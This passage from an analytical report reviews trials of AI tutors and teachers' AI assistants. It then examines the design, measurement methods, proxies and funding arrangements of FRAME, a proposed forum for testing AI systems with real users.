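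Four trials suggest that AI tutors work when teachers lead their use, but this conclusion is tentative because the trials differ in the students' ages, the subjects, the software and the tests. In the fourth, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. The trial found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly in supervised exams without AI. Li and colleagues say that even their trial, with 7,200 students, was too small to show which designs work best or where.

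CIRCLE could help by making the evidence comparable. All three teams in the table analysed what students typed, but each sorted it differently. In Sierra Leone, 5 per cent of conversations focused on getting direct answers. In Maryland, 73.8 per cent of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, a much wider category. These figures don't show how much more the Maryland students relied on the AI, but researchers could measure that with a shared construct and one set of scoring rules.

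Even with comparable measures, researchers could not tell why the results differ, because the settings would differ in other ways too. To find out, they have to vary one feature at a time. Oreopoulos and Low mention a companion experiment in the same district that randomised both access to an AI tutor and whether students had to use it after a mistake. The AI's help made students more accurate on the next question, but the effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

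The trial closest to CIRCLE's vignette took place in a chain of private schools in Turkey. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, randomly gave some teachers an AI assistant, which most used to prepare lectures, syllabuses and exercises. Their students' motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports that average achievement did not change, but that it fell among students of teachers who had been getting weaker results before the trial. Sungu suspects that these teachers used the AI's material unchanged while stronger teachers revised it. The researchers could not check this because they had not observed lessons or analysed the material. A record of how often each teacher reviewed and changed the AI's work, as in CIRCLE's example, would have let them test the idea. They could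 attribute the fall in motivation to the assistant only because they had chosen at random which teachers received it.

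## FRAME: a shared testing forum and its funding

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues called for hubs where organisations could bring their questions about AI to independent testers. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) is an attempt to build one. Schwartz and Waters set out its design in a white paper in March 2026. People would use commercial AI systems in a "testing sandbox", and a "metrics hub" would turn records of that use into indicators for people deciding whether and how to use such systems. Organisations can pay FRAME to test a system for their own purposes. FRAME had apparently published no trial results by December 2026.

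### From working group to forum

FRAME began as the AI Metrology Working Group (metrology is the science of measurement). Humane Intelligence launched the group in summer 2024 under Rumman Chowdhury, while Schwartz was still at NIST. The group aimed to improve the measurement of AI and spread the necessary skills beyond the large technology companies. Members come from industry, government, universities and civil society. They join through an open call and must contribute work and renew their membership every year, according to Virginia State University's *FRAME*.

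FRAME is based at the university's Center for Responsible AI. Schwartz and Waters, both co-founders of Civitaas, write that Civitaas manages the forum, while the university says it is managed in collaboration with Civitaas. Its day-to-day leaders are Schwartz, the FRAME director; Waters, the institutional sponsoring director; and Maurice B. Jones, a member of the center, who is operations director.

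### Variation in people and in models

Waters coined the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret outputs and fit AI into their work. Schwartz and Waters define it only in words, without a formula like the one for entropy in information theory. They think user entropy can decide whether a deployment succeeds, and they object that most evaluators treat it as noise and average it out.

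They pair it with model stochasticity, the randomness in a model's own output. A model generates words partly by chance, so the same request can produce different answers. Small changes in its settings, or in which of its internal components process a request, can also affect the result.

An invented example shows how the two combine. A bus has broken down, and dispatchers ask an AI assistant for a new route. Half mention that a road is closed and get a usable route 90 per cent of the time. The other half forget to mention it and get one 50 per cent of the time, so 70 per cent of all the routes are usable. An evaluator whose script always mentions the closure would measure about 90 per cent, however often the script ran.

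Statisticians can split the variance in such results by source. The total is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The model's randomness accounts for 0.17, the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, and the dispatchers' wording accounts for the remaining 0.04. Evaluators would have to send each wording to the model many times to measure this split.

Variation from the model and variation from the user are much harder to separate in a longer conversation, because chance differences in the model's replies change what the user types next. For example, a dispatcher who forgot to mention road closures will supply that detail if the assistant happens to ask about them in its first reply. Otherwise, the conversation goes another way. Schwartz and Waters want to model both sources of variation together, over many users and repeated sessions, but they give no equations for doing so.

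### Three layers of evidence

Schwartz and Waters sort evidence about AI into three layers. Abstract knowledge concerns what a model can do in principle and comes mostly from benchmarks. Contextual knowledge concerns one setting and comes from user research, audits and local pilots. Systematic knowledge would come from comparable observations of many settings over time. Their medical equivalents are a laboratory result, a case report and population-wide disease surveillance.

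They illustrate the layers with a study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, which *Harvard Business Review* reported in February 2026. At one US technology company, generative AI often created extra work. Employees worked on several AI-assisted tasks at once, took on a wider range of duties and found their work more intense and fragmented. Measures of the system's performance, such as its uptime, would have missed these effects. The study provides contextual knowledge that the company's managers can act on, but managers elsewhere would need repeated measurements at many companies to know whether to expect the same.

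FRAME is closer to a clinical trial than to epidemiology, because it recruits participants and sets them tasks, while epidemiologists often study what people do without being asked. Schwartz and Waters instead liken their own approach to epidemiology and current AI evaluation to a clinical trial, although benchmarks don't enrol people. FRAME's resemblance to a trial is not a disadvantage if the aim is to find causes, provided it has a suitable comparison group.

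### Inside the sandbox

Thousands of ordinary users would work remotely through realistic scenarios in their own way and report how they phrased requests, where they became confused and when they gave up or switched tools. Software would log how many steps they took and whether they overrode the AI's recommendations. For some questions FRAME would recruit a specialised panel, such as nurses or civil servants. Schwartz and Waters promise not to measure or identify participants individually, but they also want to follow effects across repeated sessions, which would require at least a pseudonym for each person.

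A script would run the same scenarios automatically. Both the human and scripted sessions are then scored twice. "Contextual scoring" uses categories that evaluators draw up after observing what people do, such as ignoring the AI, consulting it and then verifying the answer, following it despite doubts, or abandoning it for an older tool. A language model also applies the same categories to every session.

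These categories are descriptive, as Schwartz had recommended in her newsletter. Schwartz and Waters treat the language model's scores as a baseline for comparison with the human-grounded scores. As with CIRCLE, settling the measures after the trial is a problem. Evaluators could avoid it by defining the categories in one round of testing and applying them unchanged in the next.

In the white paper's transport example, a sponsor wants to know which steps in routing, handling exceptions and notifying customers it can leave entirely to AI, and which still need dispatchers to check or correct the output. FRAME's members and the sponsor write the scenarios together. Any participant can attempt a simplified task, and people with the relevant skills get a specialised one.

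Suppose the assistant has to draft a notice telling passengers of the broken-down bus where to catch a replacement. Dispatchers complete the scenario 200 times and the script runs it 200 times. The invented figures below are the percentages of final notices that name the wrong stop:

| | Contextual scoring | Language-model scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted runs | 4% | 3% |
| Dispatchers' sessions | 12% | 6% |

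Under contextual scoring, the dispatchers' sessions produce three times as many wrong notices as the script. Schwartz and Waters call such a difference the "reality gap". The sessions could also produce fewer wrong notices than the script, if dispatchers corrected most of the assistant's mistakes.

The company needs all four figures because the fully automated result (3 per cent) and the fully human one (12 per cent) alone would not show how much of the 9-point difference came from the dispatchers and how much from the scoring. The language model comes close to the contextual score on scripted runs, but in the dispatchers' sessions it finds only half as many errors as contextual scoring does. An evaluator who checked the language model only on scripted runs would trust it too much.

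The session records could also help identify a remedy. Suppose 18 of the dispatchers' 24 wrong notices came from 50 sessions in which they followed the assistant despite doubts. The error rate in those sessions is 36 per cent, against 4 per cent in the other 150, so the dispatchers' doubts were evidently a useful warning of mistakes. If they had checked the notice whenever they had doubts, and had always found the mistake, the overall error rate would have fallen from 12 to 3 per cent.

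A script cannot ignore the assistant or give up on it, so the categories about reliance apply only to the human sessions. A more serious limit is that both the human and the scripted sessions involve AI. To find out whether the assistant saves time or prevents errors, the sponsor needs a third group of dispatchers who do the same task without it. Some participants will choose to ignore the assistant, but they may be the most experienced, which would distort a comparison with the rest. Schwartz and Waters say that their approach supports quasi-experiments and can provide causal evidence, but the two streams they describe don't include a group working without AI.

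### The metrics hub

The hub would sort the sandbox results into six families of indicators. Schwartz and Waters offer examples for each and expect the exact indicators to vary:

| Family | Possible indicators |
|---|---|
| Usage and reach | How many participants use a system, how often and for which tasks |
| Tasks and interaction | Errors, rework, workarounds and over-reliance |
| Access | Success in different languages and dialects; compatibility with assistive technology |
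| Risk and harm | Time spent noticing and correcting misleading output; "binge-like" use |
| Organisational value | Changes in decision speed, appeals and complaints |
| Culture and society | Changes in how people find information and use language |

The sandbox could measure some of these directly, such as rework and access problems. Usage is harder to measure, because people who have joined a panel to try AI systems will use them more readily than busy employees would. To measure organisational value, FRAME would link what participants did to indicators the sponsor already keeps. If participants' language changed over several years, the cause might be anything from social media to a new job, so evaluators would need to follow similar people outside the panels.

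Schwartz and Waters want results that are tailored to each sponsor and comparable between sponsors, and these aims conflict. If a bus company counts every edited notice as rework, and a hospital counts only notes that a nurse has rewritten from scratch, nobody can usefully compare their rework rates. A small core of indicators with fixed definitions would solve this. The planned shared catalogue could provide that core, but the white paper contains no formulas. Schwartz and Waters deliberately left them out, saying that FRAME will publish its metrics after refining and validating them.

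The records would also supply data for two products. "Community models" are digital summaries of how different groups used a system, which other organisations could consult without running their own trial. "Digital twins" are simulated users, tuned to the behaviour of real participants, for automated testing. Both would go out of date as people and models changed, so the standing panels would have to keep providing new observations.

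### Can a panel stand in for a workplace?

Waters, in *Human Subjects Research*, calls studies of people the only way to get past laboratory benchmarks and find out whether AI benefits anyone. FRAME does not collect data from inside organisations. Its members would instead learn how a workplace operates and recreate it in a sandbox, with stand-in scenarios and suitably qualified participants. Schwartz and Waters call this "contextual mimicry", but it is not the same as studying people at work.

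This protects confidential data and lets several organisations use one panel. It would probably work well for a self-contained task such as drafting the bus notice, but it would have missed much of what the Berkeley researchers found. Employees at the technology company gradually took on more duties because AI had made them seem manageable. A participant who stops after one task cannot widen their job and has no colleagues to pass extra work to. The Berkeley study, which Schwartz and Waters chose to illustrate the value of evidence from real use, is therefore a good argument for going into workplaces as well.

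Participants' motivation also differs from that of real dispatchers because they have less at stake. Haduong's *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions* starts from the observation that people behave more realistically when they are absorbed in a task and care about it for its own sake. She finds that simple changes to the setting, subject or incentives can make a task more absorbing. FRAME could, for example, show participants the complaints that a wrong notice had caused, or reward accuracy instead of paying a flat fee. Such changes should narrow the gap, but only a comparison with real dispatchers would show by how much.

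In *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation* (July 2025), Waters describes a proxy as an indicator that correlates with something hard to observe. Her clearest example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark that tests models on knowledge related to dangerous weapons instead of the hazardous knowledge itself. The white paper gives severe emotional dependence on a chatbot as an example of something that needs a proxy scenario. Inducing it in participants would be unethical, so FRAME would study the mechanisms behind it in milder situations.

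Waters warns that a poor proxy can lead developers to optimise for the wrong outcome. Schwartz and Waters repeat the warning with the example of an evaluator who assumes a system is safe because it passes a safety filter. A filter that searches for "self-harm" may block a public health campaign along with messages that encourage self-injury.

Another of Waters's examples shows how hard it is to choose a good proxy. She suggests that evaluators could observe how a diagnostic tool changes doctors' decisions, as a sign of later improvements in care. The AI feedback in the Nigerian clinics, described in the TRAILS agenda, would have counted as a success by that measure, although it did not significantly improve diagnosis or treatment. Correlation with the outcome is not enough to make a good proxy, because a tool can change the proxy without changing the outcome.

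The remedy is to measure the proxy and the real outcome together where possible. A bus company could compare its dispatchers' error rates in the sandbox with those in its own records over the following months. FRAME would not need to see the records, but the company would have to publish the comparison before anyone else could rely on it. Emotional dependence is harder to check because researchers would have to find people who had already developed it and see whether they behaved differently in the milder scenario.

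The scripts also need checking, as NIST's ARIA pilot shows. The script for its Meal Planner scenario contains repeated questions about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, first for a vegetarian, then for someone with a nut allergy, then with the request "the more raw, the better", and then for a coeliac. These odd questions may partly explain why the application scored so much worse with the script than with field testers, who planned meals they chose themselves. FRAME's rule that people and scripts work on the same scenarios would make the comparison fairer, but a script can still contain requests that no real user would make.

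### Who pays and who decides

FRAME offers three paid arrangements, though Schwartz and Waters don't give prices. A sponsor can fund a trial of a system, such as a benefits chatbot or a newsroom tool, for its own purposes. It can have FRAME assemble a specialised panel, either for a short study or to follow the same people over time. Or it can license the community models and detailed metrics to compare its own pilots with wider patterns. Some headline indicators would appear on public dashboards.

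Sharing the cost makes sense because few organisations could afford to recruit and verify thousands of participants for a single decision, and a permanent panel could serve many of them. Sponsors who have not yet bought a system also have good reason to want accurate results. That incentive is weaker for a manager who has to justify a purchase already made, or for an AI company that wants favourable results for its own product. The description of the paid arrangements does not exclude either kind of sponsor.

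In a footnote, Schwartz and Waters promise a "strict firewall" between sponsors and the scientific work. Sponsors may ask questions and fund studies, but the university's policies govern the methods, analysis and publication. This would prevent a sponsor from rewriting an unwelcome finding. However, sponsors help write the scenarios, and the choice of scenario can determine the result. A bus company that supplied only simple breakdowns would get a lower error rate than one that included closed roads and passengers in wheelchairs. The promise also does not commit FRAME to publishing every trial.

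The firewall does not cover Civitaas either. The firm manages the forum and also sells testing, so it could gain from FRAME's work even if no sponsor interfered. Schwartz and Waters describe the university as a host and sponsor that does not benefit commercially, and they say the structure has robust protections against conflicts of interest. Virginia State University also says the structure safeguards independence. Neither account explains what the protections are. Waters is both the institutional sponsoring director and a co-founder of Civitaas, so someone without a stake in the firm should approve its contracts and fees. The university may already have such an arrangement, but FRAME's page does not describe one. There is no evidence that anyone has misused these overlapping roles.

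Outsiders can see who leads FRAME and what it promises. Schwartz and Waters also promise to publish the scoring categories and rules, which would let other researchers question them or apply them to their own data. The names of any current sponsors, the contracts, and Civitaas's share of the money are not public.

It is also unclear how much of the sandbox exists. The white paper says in one place that FRAME "is developing" its infrastructure, but elsewhere describes the sandbox as if it were already running. The university's page listed no trials or sponsors in November 2026. If trials begin, FRAME could list each sponsor, question and set of scenarios in a public register before testing starts, so that anyone could see which results were never published.
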